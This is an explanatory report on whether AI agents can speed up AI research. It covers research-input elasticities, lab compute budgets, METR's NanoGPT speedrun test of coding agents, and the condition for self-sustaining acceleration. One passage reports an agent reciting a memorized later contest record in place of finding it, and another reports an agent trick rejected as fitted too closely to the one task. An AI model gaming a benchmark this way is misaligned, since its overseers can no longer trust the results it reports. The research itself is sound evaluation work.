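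Davidson adds that economists count workers without allowing for how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the point is sound, because better researchers choose better experiments, and adding a thousand average researchers may not improve those choices.

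The central disagreement is about how much compute a useful experiment needs. Forethought suggests that abundant labour could save compute by running smaller tests, designing them better, stopping failing runs early and making every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of the small test run, so factory data may exaggerate the bottleneck. In the extreme case, enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no separate compute for experiments. Davidson says this would never be practical and uses it only to show that there can't strictly be a fixed ceiling.

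Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many tests on models of a given capability with the same chips, so both inputs to research grow. But this doesn't help if tests have to scale with the largest training run, because a test that needs 1% of that run's compute will still need 1% after the algorithms improve. A laboratory could get around this by holding the capability of its largest models steady for a while and using its efficiency gains to run more experiments.

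Davidson has two replies to the claim that ideas must be tested near frontier scale. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If a shortage of such experiments limited progress, he argues, progress should have slowed.

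The second reply shows only that near-frontier experiments were not the main constraint while researchers were scarce. An input becomes a bottleneck when the others are abundant, and no laboratory has yet had a million researchers competing for its chips. The scaling tests by Gundlach and colleagues give some support to both sides. With a small test, a laboratory could have correctly ranked the Transformer above the older LSTM, but it would have underestimated the benefit by a factor of almost four, even within the range they tested. Small tests may therefore be good enough to find large improvements but poor at finding ideas that help only at scale.

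Davidson argues for a high elasticity mainly because low ones imply ceilings he finds implausible. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, he rejects a maximum below ten times the current pace and doubts one below thirty. The elasticity these limits imply depends on his equal weights for labour and compute, which he treats as a minor detail. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, an elasticity of 0.83 gives a ceiling of about 7.6, rather than the 32 he calculates. A ceiling above ten would then require an elasticity of at least 0.85, and one above thirty at least 0.89. Anyone who puts that much weight on compute therefore has to accept a higher elasticity than he does or reject his intuition about the ceiling.

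He still gives a moderate 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden treat experiment compute as a separate input and hold it constant. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven acceleration would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

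### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

Ho and Whitfill argue that more theory and statistical analysis of existing data will do little to settle the question, and that researchers should run experiments. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much innovation each achieves. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck than sceptics think.

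The Jones law has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers and no compute constraint, it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of algorithms limits how much new effort can achieve, but this version is harder to estimate.

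Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that finding out whether an idea works at frontier scale requires a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. The scaling tests by Gundlach and colleagues are a step towards Ho and Whitfill's second proposal, though the largest networks tested were tiny by current standards. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still hoping for trials with randomised budgets. They call such trials expensive and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to cut the cost.

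Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an even simpler method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The third answer helps distinguish the loss caused by parallel work from the effect of imperfect substitution between researchers and compute. But doublings are too small to reveal the elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 39% if it is 0.8 and by 41% if it is 1. No manager can judge progress that precisely. Asking about a hundredfold increase in researchers would separate the three cases clearly (about 2, 5 and 10 times the effort), but managers have no experience of such an increase.

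### Research judgement in the AI Futures Model

Forecasters can't wait for these measurements. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecast of when AI systems will fully automate coding and later surpass people at nearly all cognitive work. The version from December 2025 puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it expects a smaller research speed-up before that point. Its account of research has four parts:

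1. AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks as effective compute rises. The tasks combine with an elasticity of only one-third, so those that AI can't yet do hold back the rest.
2. The model raises total coding labour to a power of about 0.5 to allow for duplicated work. A hundred times the labour counts as ten times.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute then combine in a constant-elasticity function, which gives the rate at which a laboratory gets through experiments. Compute has diminishing returns of its own, so ten times as much counts as about 4.5 times.
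4. The model multiplies the rate of experiments by research judgement, often called "research taste", which is the ability to choose experiments worth running.

The result is the research effort used in the Jones law. The forecasters' median substitution parameter between coding labour and compute is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87. That is close to the top of the economic estimates and inside Davidson's preferred range. It rests on judgements about hypothetical cases, such as how much faster research would go with ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. The uncertainty is enormous, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

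Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are equal, compute is fixed and coding labour grows 10,000-fold. After the allowance for duplicated work, this counts as a 100-fold increase in labour, and the laboratory runs experiments about 6.7 times as fast. The model multiplies this speed by researchers' judgement. It assumes that a researcher in the top 0.1% has 3.7 times the judgement of a median one, so replacing median judgement with that level would raise research effort to about 25 times the original.

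In the AI Futures Project's equations, fixed compute therefore limits how much extra coding can speed up research, but a laboratory with fixed chips and unlimited coders can still speed up as long as its AI systems get better at choosing experiments. This fits Davidson's point that economic estimates leave out the quality of workers, and it lets the forecast get past the compute bottleneck without relying on a high elasticity.

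The model also moves much of the uncertainty into AI judgement, which nobody has measured well. It assumes that this judgement keeps improving regularly as effective compute grows, far beyond the human range. A survey with 12 respondents supports the assumed pattern among human researchers, but no comparable evidence exists for AI systems that are better than any person. Human researchers also learn much of their judgement by seeing how experiments turn out. The model ties AI judgement to effective compute, with no separate role for the number of experiments a laboratory has run. If AI researchers have to learn in the same way, a shortage of experiment compute would slow the growth of their judgement too.

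## How laboratories divide their compute and what AI-run experiments return

A laboratory's budget gives some evidence of how much each research input matters. If it spends ten times as much on experiments as on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own), its managers presumably think the experiments contribute more. Economists can make this inference exact if the laboratory buys its research effort as cheaply as it can.

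### From spending shares to elasticities

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on experiment compute, $30 million on human researchers and $10 million on inference compute for AI researchers. If an extra dollar of experiments added more research effort than an extra dollar of salaries, the laboratory could move money from salaries to experiments and get more research effort without spending more. It would keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each input added the same research effort.

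At that point, 1% more experiment compute costs $600,000 and 1% more researchers costs $300,000. An extra dollar adds the same effort whichever input it buys, so the extra compute adds twice as much effort as the extra researchers. If 1% more of everything gives 1% more effort, the elasticities must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as the spending shares.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the rule for any number of inputs X_i with prices p_i:

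1. To get a given amount of effort R at the lowest cost, the laboratory needs p_i = μ × ∂R/∂X_i for every input, where μ is the cost of one more unit of effort.
2. Multiplying both sides by X_i gives the spending on input i, which is μ × X_i × ∂R/∂X_i.
3. With constant returns to scale, the terms X_i × ∂R/∂X_i add up to R, so total spending is μ × R.
4. Dividing the spending on input i by total spending gives its share, (X_i / R) × ∂R/∂X_i, which is the definition of the elasticity.

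Constant returns to scale is compatible with the fact that a laboratory with twice as much of every input rarely makes twice the progress. The assumption applies to research effort, which is only an index, and the exponent λ in the Jones law already accounts for the loss from parallel work.

The assumption that laboratories minimise their costs is harder to defend. Managers must guess what each input contributes, so a laboratory that overrates large experiments will spend too much on them. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the spending shares would then reflect the laboratory's beliefs, but they still consider the shares informative.

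An input's elasticity can also differ from its share of spending when the input is in short supply. Suppose the laboratory in the example wants more chips but can't get them, and its last dollar of experiment compute adds twice as much effort as its last dollar on anything else. The elasticity of experiment compute is then 0.75, although its share of spending is still 0.6.

Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it was short of compute and had more customer demand than it could serve, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A chip that Anthropic uses for research therefore costs it the revenue the chip could have earned from customers, which may be well above the rental price in its accounts.

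Even when the rule holds, it applies only to small changes from the current mix of research labour and experiment compute. If the two inputs have equal shares and an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, a hundredfold increase in research labour raises the elasticity of experiment compute from 0.5 to 0.76. A modeller therefore can't use today's budgets directly to estimate what compute would contribute after AI has automated research.

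### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, based on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. According to those reports, training compute cost $3 billion and research compute cost $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion for both categories.

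Epoch AI combined the categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. If OpenAI counts many of its trial runs as training, the one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu used badly understates experiment compute.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs at about $500 million. Most of this was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives roughly $400 million for GPT-4.5. The top of all three gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of R&D compute spending. The exact percentage is uncertain, partly because the investor documents included projections for the last months of 2024, but final runs almost certainly accounted for less than half of the spending.

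Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
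|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods the leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

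The remaining 77% to 90% pays for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never release. These percentages are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

To use these figures in the allocation rule, a modeller has to add salaries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. That leaves about $67 of every $100 for compute. If 90% of that compute goes to experiments, experiments cost about $60 and final runs about $7. Final runs don't count as research effort, so experiments make up 60/93, or about 64%, of research spending. Under the allocation rule, 1% more experiment compute would raise research effort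 by about 0.64%. The 64% share falls within the 59% to 75% that Ho and Whitfill used for compute.

Laboratories also divide their compute between research and customers, and the two leading American companies have moved in opposite directions. The press figures for OpenAI imply that R&D took almost three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half and half. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's R&D compute spending still rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, because its total compute spending grew so fast.

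Training, research and internal use made up at least 51% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on these uses rose from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion between those periods. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that total compute spending has kept growing since, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

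### The growing bill for AI researchers

The most useful figure on automated research would be the share of spending that goes to inference for AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. The closest substitute comes from OpenAI, which reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold.

A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started below 1%. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.1% to 10%. OpenAI's statement is compatible with either, and the difference matters a great deal because, by the allocation rule, the elasticity of research effort to AI labour would be close to 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

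A later OpenAI chart, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on his website, shows the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rising from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year and uses $600,000 of experiment compute, agents would account for about 14% of research spending. Higher salaries or more experiments per researcher would reduce that percentage.

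Spending on agents could also run ahead of their value. Researchers who don't pay for their own agents have little reason to stop when the last dollar adds less than it would elsewhere, and a company may overspend for a few months to learn how to use a new tool. But the growth is too large to ignore in a model. The Cobb-Douglas function, often used to model research effort, keeps each input's elasticity constant, so a cost-minimising laboratory would also keep each input's share of spending constant. A hundredfold change in six months makes this function, with fixed weights, a poor description of what OpenAI was doing.

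### People and AI agents on the same task

Measuring what the agents achieve for the money would be better than inferring it from budgets. METR (2026) tried this in *Expenditure horizon* with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 over 82 records. In an earlier note, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents.

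The model in the contest has 124 million parameters, far fewer than any frontier model. The work is still similar to real AI research, and Muon, a training method invented for the contest, has become widely used elsewhere.

METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the contributors remembered. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

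That figure is probably too low. One of the contributors told METR that he had also spent around 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours of direct work that the two contributors reported for an average record. Including this time could roughly double the cost of human progress.

METR then gave six AI models, working as autonomous agents, the record-holding code from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Over five days, each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 on running the agent and renting the chips. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions will sometimes get a better time by luck. METR therefore ran each promising solution more than 40 times before counting it as an improvement.

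The results can be expressed as an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best were Claude Opus 4.8, which cut training time by about 1.5% (a horizon of $3,300), and GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1% (a horizon of $2,300).

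An improvement of 1.5% saves little more than a second, and is equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, for example, but rejected a trick that stopped training part of the network just before it reached the target, because the trick was too closely fitted to this one task.

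Running experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors each used only $3,000 to $4,000 of chip time across all their records, and one told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips and they had no strong reason to economise, so their spending doesn't show that agents inherently need more compute. METR expects that a more efficient set-up would reach the same improvements for less money, but doubts that it would produce larger ones.

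### Average and marginal returns

When METR repeated its calculation with human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 for each 1%, the horizons for Opus 4.8 were $120 and $14,400, so the measure is very sensitive to how people's time is valued. Each horizon also gives a point on the agent's own curve. For instance, at a human cost of $2,500 for each 1%, a horizon of $3,300 means the agent had achieved 3,300/2,500, or 1.32%, after spending $3,300.

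The table uses these points to separate the average return from the marginal return, which is the return on the next dollar spent. Because the $14,400 horizon exceeds the $10,000 budget, the last row uses the 1.44% implied by that horizon as the agent's final result.

| Spent by Opus 4.8 so far | Improvement so far | Average cost of 1% | Cost of 1% since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $1,000 | – |
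| $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,500 | $2,650 |
| $10,000 | 1.44% | $6,900 | $56,000 |

On average, the agent cost less than three times as much as a person per 1% improvement, but over its last $6,700 it cost more than twenty times as much. GPT-5.5 levelled off even more sharply, reaching 0.92% after $2,300 and only 0.94% after $9,400. These are single runs on one task, so the exact costs mean little, but both agents made nearly all their progress early.

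Average returns were misleading for people too. METR estimates that human contributors put about $250,000 worth of time into the contest. Each 1% improvement cost about $200 for roughly the first $50,000 of that time and about $2,500 after that. The average over the whole contest is therefore roughly $760 per 1%, and anyone who used it to plan the next year's work would expect more than three times as much progress as the later rate implies.

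The early gains took little effort partly because contestants were copying methods that other people had already done the work to invent. Since then, each 1% improvement has taken a surprisingly steady 16 hours or so, while the training speed roughly doubled. METR doubts that this would continue over a wider range, but the pattern is still very different from that of the agents, whose gains flattened within a few thousand dollars of spending.

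An investor deciding whether to spend another billion dollars on AI research needs to know the marginal return on that money. Evidence that AI has already produced valuable research is a poor guide to that return, because the most valuable results may have come from the earliest spending.

### Why running the agent again doesn't help

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, a laboratory can't get twice the gain just by running the agent again. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty offered an explanation in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026). As METR summarises the model, agents can find only some types of improvement, like pickers who can reach only the lower branches of a tree. Once those branches are bare, more hours of picking bring in very little.

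Suppose an agent can find improvements worth 2% in total, and with each $1,000 spent it finds half of what is left. Suppose also that people find improvements at a steady cost of $2,500 per 1%, or 0.4% per $1,000.

- After $1,000, the agent has gained 1% and a person would have gained 0.4%.
- After $2,000, the agent has gained 1.5% and a person would have gained 0.8%.
- After $5,000, the agent has gained 1.94% and a person would have gained 2%.

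The agent's expenditure horizon is therefore a little under $5,000. But the laboratory should switch to people after spending $2,000, because the agent's third $1,000 adds only 0.25%, while a person would add 0.4% for the same money. The 1.5% the agent has added by then would have cost $3,750 in human work, so using the agent saves $1,750. METR notes that this saving is a better measure of an agent's worth than the horizon, though harder to estimate.

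The model also predicts that an agent's advantage over people depends on how much work other agents have already done on the problem, not on how much people have done. People pick apples from the whole tree, so they leave about the same proportion on the low branches as on the high ones. Agents pick specifically from the low branches, which leaves less for later agents. METR's starting code already included some improvements made by agents, which may have left less for its own agents to find.

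If this is right, a laboratory's returns from running more copies of the same model diminish quickly, but a better model can reach branches that the old one couldn't. METR's results fit this so far. GPT-5 found no lasting improvements, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since METR's test, which would probably have longer horizons. For a model of investment, this means the return on inference compute depends on both how much inference a laboratory buys and how fast AI capabilities improve.

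Agents may eventually keep finding improvements for at least as long as people do. The two curves would then never cross, so the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR suggests that from then on, agents' returns be measured the way it measures people's, in dollars per 1% improvement.

### Easier tests and harder research

The agents look much more capable in AI companies' own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on research problems such as making training code run faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the results, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often failed at complicated debugging. Forty hours of work at METR's wage of $150 an hour would cost $6,000, even before counting experiments, which is nearly twice the horizon METR found for Opus 4.8.

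The apple-picking model may explain the gap. A test problem usually starts from code that nobody has tried hard to improve, so many easy improvements remain. The NanoGPT contestants had already spent almost two years improving their code. Frontier laboratories' training code has also had years of expert attention, so the NanoGPT results are probably a better guide to what an agent could add there.

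Agents may also repeat memorized answers instead of finding them. When METR started some runs from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from the contest, then named one from a later record. METR left these runs out of its results. It found no sign that any model had memorized the records set after March 2026, so memorization is unlikely to explain the gains in the main test.

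All these tests have a score that the agent can try to raise, but much of research doesn't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more open-ended work, using research questions from existing papers. The agents managed the engineering, but the original authors rejected the agents' papers. A few case studies can't establish how often this would happen, but they suggest that the cost of running an experiment could fall a long way before agents become good at deciding which experiments are worth doing or what the results mean.

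METR tested agents working alone, but in most laboratories people and agents work together. A person who directs an agent towards promising ideas might get much more than $3,300 worth of progress from it. METR considers this plausible but also cites evidence that AI help can make people less productive. Researchers report large productivity gains in surveys, but these are hard to convert into progress per dollar.

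NanoGPT and frontier research may differ even more in how much it costs to check a result. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of its solution, which was feasible because each training run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that developers may need millions of dollars of compute to test whether a new pre-training method works on a frontier model. Even at $1 million a test, 650 versions would cost $650 million, so an agent that relies on trial and error would have to learn most of what it needs from much smaller runs.

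## When AI progress can sustain its own acceleration

AI agents already make some AI research cheaper, and better agents will presumably make more of it cheaper. Such feedback loops are common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of better chips running better chip-design tools. A forecast depends on whether the AI research loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without more people or chips.

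Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises as efficiency itself rises, with outside inputs such as human labour and training compute held fixed. Under the Jones law, machines able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good had assumed in 1965 that such machines would "unquestionably" cause one. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time.

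### The condition

In the Jones law, the flow of new discoveries depends on research effort, with exponent λ, and on the existing level of efficiency, with exponent φ. Once AI does some of the research, effort depends on efficiency too. The condition comes from following a 1% improvement in efficiency around the loop, with people and chips fixed:

1. The improvement raises AI capability by c%.
2. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by b%, so effort rises by b × c%.
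3. The extra effort raises the flow of discoveries by λ × b × c%, and the higher level of efficiency changes it by another φ%.
4. The growth rate of efficiency increases if the flow rises by more than 1%, which requires φ + λ × b × c > 1.
5. If φ is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives λ/(1−φ) × b × c > 1.

Acceleration sustains itself when b × c × λ/(1−φ) is greater than one. Here b is how strongly research effort responds to capability, c is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, and λ/(1−φ) is the return to research.

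Even when the product is below one, the loop can speed up algorithmic progress substantially. If the laboratory's people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, the same equations imply that the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − product), though Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation. With a product of 0.2, algorithms improve 25% faster than they would without feedback. With 0.5 they improve twice as fast, and with 0.9 ten times as fast.

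### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. They define capability as the exponential of this score, so each additional point represents the same proportional gain in capability. The choice of scale affects b and c individually but not their product.

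Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at about 6.5 from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute, so doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Nobody has a comparable direct measurement for algorithms, so they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much as doubling compute. Scaling tests by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption, since some algorithms help much more in large runs, but Cunningham and colleagues still consider c the best-measured part of the condition.

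With the return to research set at the placeholder value of 1, the condition becomes b > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

A return of 1 means that after efficiency doubles, a laboratory needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so the threshold is met only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort.

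To estimate how much capability has contributed, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. There was no clear evidence at the time that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, or one doubling every 8 points. That is much slower than a doubling every 4.5 points, and it makes the product of the three factors about 0.56.

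### What researchers say about their own productivity

The fourfold figure comes from a survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues report gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026. If those gains had built up over the same 16 points, they would be only 2–4% per point.

Even the lower figures may exaggerate the effect on research. Respondents have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and such guesses are unreliable. In a 2025 study of experienced open-source developers, Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools reduced productivity. AI also changes which tasks people do. An engineer who asks an agent for ten charts may honestly report saving the hours it would have taken to draw them by hand, even though nobody would have drawn them without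 AI and they add little to the research.

The most important reason is that a researcher's tasks are only one part of research effort. If engineers write code four times as fast but wait just as long for experiments, the laboratory doesn't do four times as much research. Cunningham and colleagues make this point but don't quantify it. The spending shares derived earlier are about 36% for salaries and 64% for experiments. With those weights in a Cobb-Douglas function, quadrupling labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.6. That is 3% a point, which brings the product down to about 0.2. If labour and compute are harder to substitute than the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, the gain is smaller still.

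This correction could go too far, because better AI may also help researchers choose and design experiments, which would make compute more productive. A little evidence supports this. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose results Cunningham and colleagues cite, compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

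Favaro and Clark also report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Even if every line counted as research and the whole increase had come within the 16 points, effort would have doubled about every 5.3 points, which also falls just short of the threshold.

The figure of 9% a point assumes that the gain was steady. Cunningham and colleagues expect b to be rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have been about 17% a point over those 8, which is above the threshold. A two-year average therefore can't rule out that the loop has recently become much stronger. It would help to run a randomised trial that gives researchers models of different capability and compares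 how much research they finish.

### How easily the verdict changes

The return to research is at least as uncertain as the productivity figures. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated in 2026, and effort still triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point. The reported 9% then exceeds the threshold, and the product rises to 1.18. Cunningham and colleagues list the tenfold estimate among their data but don't run the calibration with it. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they used.

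The reversal is less convincing than it looks, because a tenfold rate fits badly with a c of 6.5. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add 15 ECI points a year. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. But Claude models took more than a year to gain 16 points. Even if they had gained all 16 in one year, c would have to be about 4.2 to fit a tenfold gain in efficiency and a 4.5-fold gain in compute, and the product would fall back to 0.76. The tenfold rate reverses the conclusion only if the compute used to train Claude hardly grew over the period, which outsiders can't check. The original threefold rate fits Claude's gains fairly well, since with a c of 6.5 and the same growth in compute it implies about 17 points a year.

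Another formula in the same paper does not use surveys. It treats AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by their quality, where quality is capability raised to an exponent γ. (This γ is unrelated to the weight on compute in the constant-elasticity function.) Under the allocation rule described earlier, b equals γ times inference's share of research spending.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 Epoch AI study of how developers can trade training compute against inference compute. For b to reach 0.154, inference would have to take 51% of research spending if γ is 0.3, and an impossible 103% if γ is 0.15. In the earlier illustration based on OpenAI's spending on coding agents, the share was about 14%, which gives a product of at most 0.27.

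| Assumptions | Return to research | Extra research effort per ECI point (b) | Response of capability (c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain counts in full | 1.0 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 0.56 |
| Fourfold gain applies to labour only | 1.0 | 0.031 | 6.5 | 0.20 |
| Inference takes 14% of spending, γ is 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.042 | 6.5 | 0.27 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, gain counts in full | 2.1 | 0.087 | 6.5 | 1.18 |
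| As above, with c adjusted to fit Claude's progress | 2.1 | 0.087 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| Tenfold a year, gain applies to labour only | 2.1 | 0.031 | 6.5 | 0.42 |

Only the first row uses the inputs that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their calibration. The one row above 1 depends on both a high rate of algorithmic progress and a survey answer taken at face value, so it looks unlikely that the loop was already self-sustaining in mid-2026. The table doesn't support much more than that. The γ in the spending formula comes from older models and combines two studies of different tasks. The formula also treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones, so it leaves out work that no number of weaker models could do, which is the most important thing a better model can contribute.

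Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study also thought such an acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%. Those forecasts were made before most of the recent growth in spending on coding agents.

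### Acceleration from software alone

The calibration describes laboratories where people still do much of the research. Most worries about an intelligence explosion concern a later stage, when AI does all the research and the chips stay the same.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that in the simplest model of that stage, progress accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers in this model, so b × c in the three-factor condition is exactly 1.

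In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has grown, and conclude that software is probably improving faster. If so, they argue, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without additional chips.

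Their main weakness is that they measure research effort by the number of human researchers, which leaves out experiment compute. Correcting for fixed compute brought Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

However, the simplest model leaves out improvements in the quality of AI researchers. Ord calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its AI researchers to make AI more intelligent.

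A rough calculation can include both corrections. Suppose AI does all research labour, labour keeps its 36% weight, and experiment compute stays fixed. A 1% improvement in algorithms lets the laboratory run 1% more AI researchers, assuming it reduces the compute needed to run models as much as the compute needed to train them. It also raises the researchers' quality by 1–2%, if c is 6.5 and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. AI labour therefore grows by 2–3%, and research effort by 0.7–1.05%. With a return of 1, the product is between 0.7 and 1.05.

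So full automation would bring the feedback loop close to the threshold for sustained acceleration but might not push it above. The weight on labour matters as much as any other factor. If researchers and compute are hard to substitute for each other, that weight shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant, and a loop that starts above the threshold soon falls below it.

### Research that is never fully automated

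Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops the convenient assumption of full automation, which may never happen. In his model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking as AI improves but never reaches zero. Research tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with a calibrated elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the human tasks limit total output however much AI labour the laboratory has.

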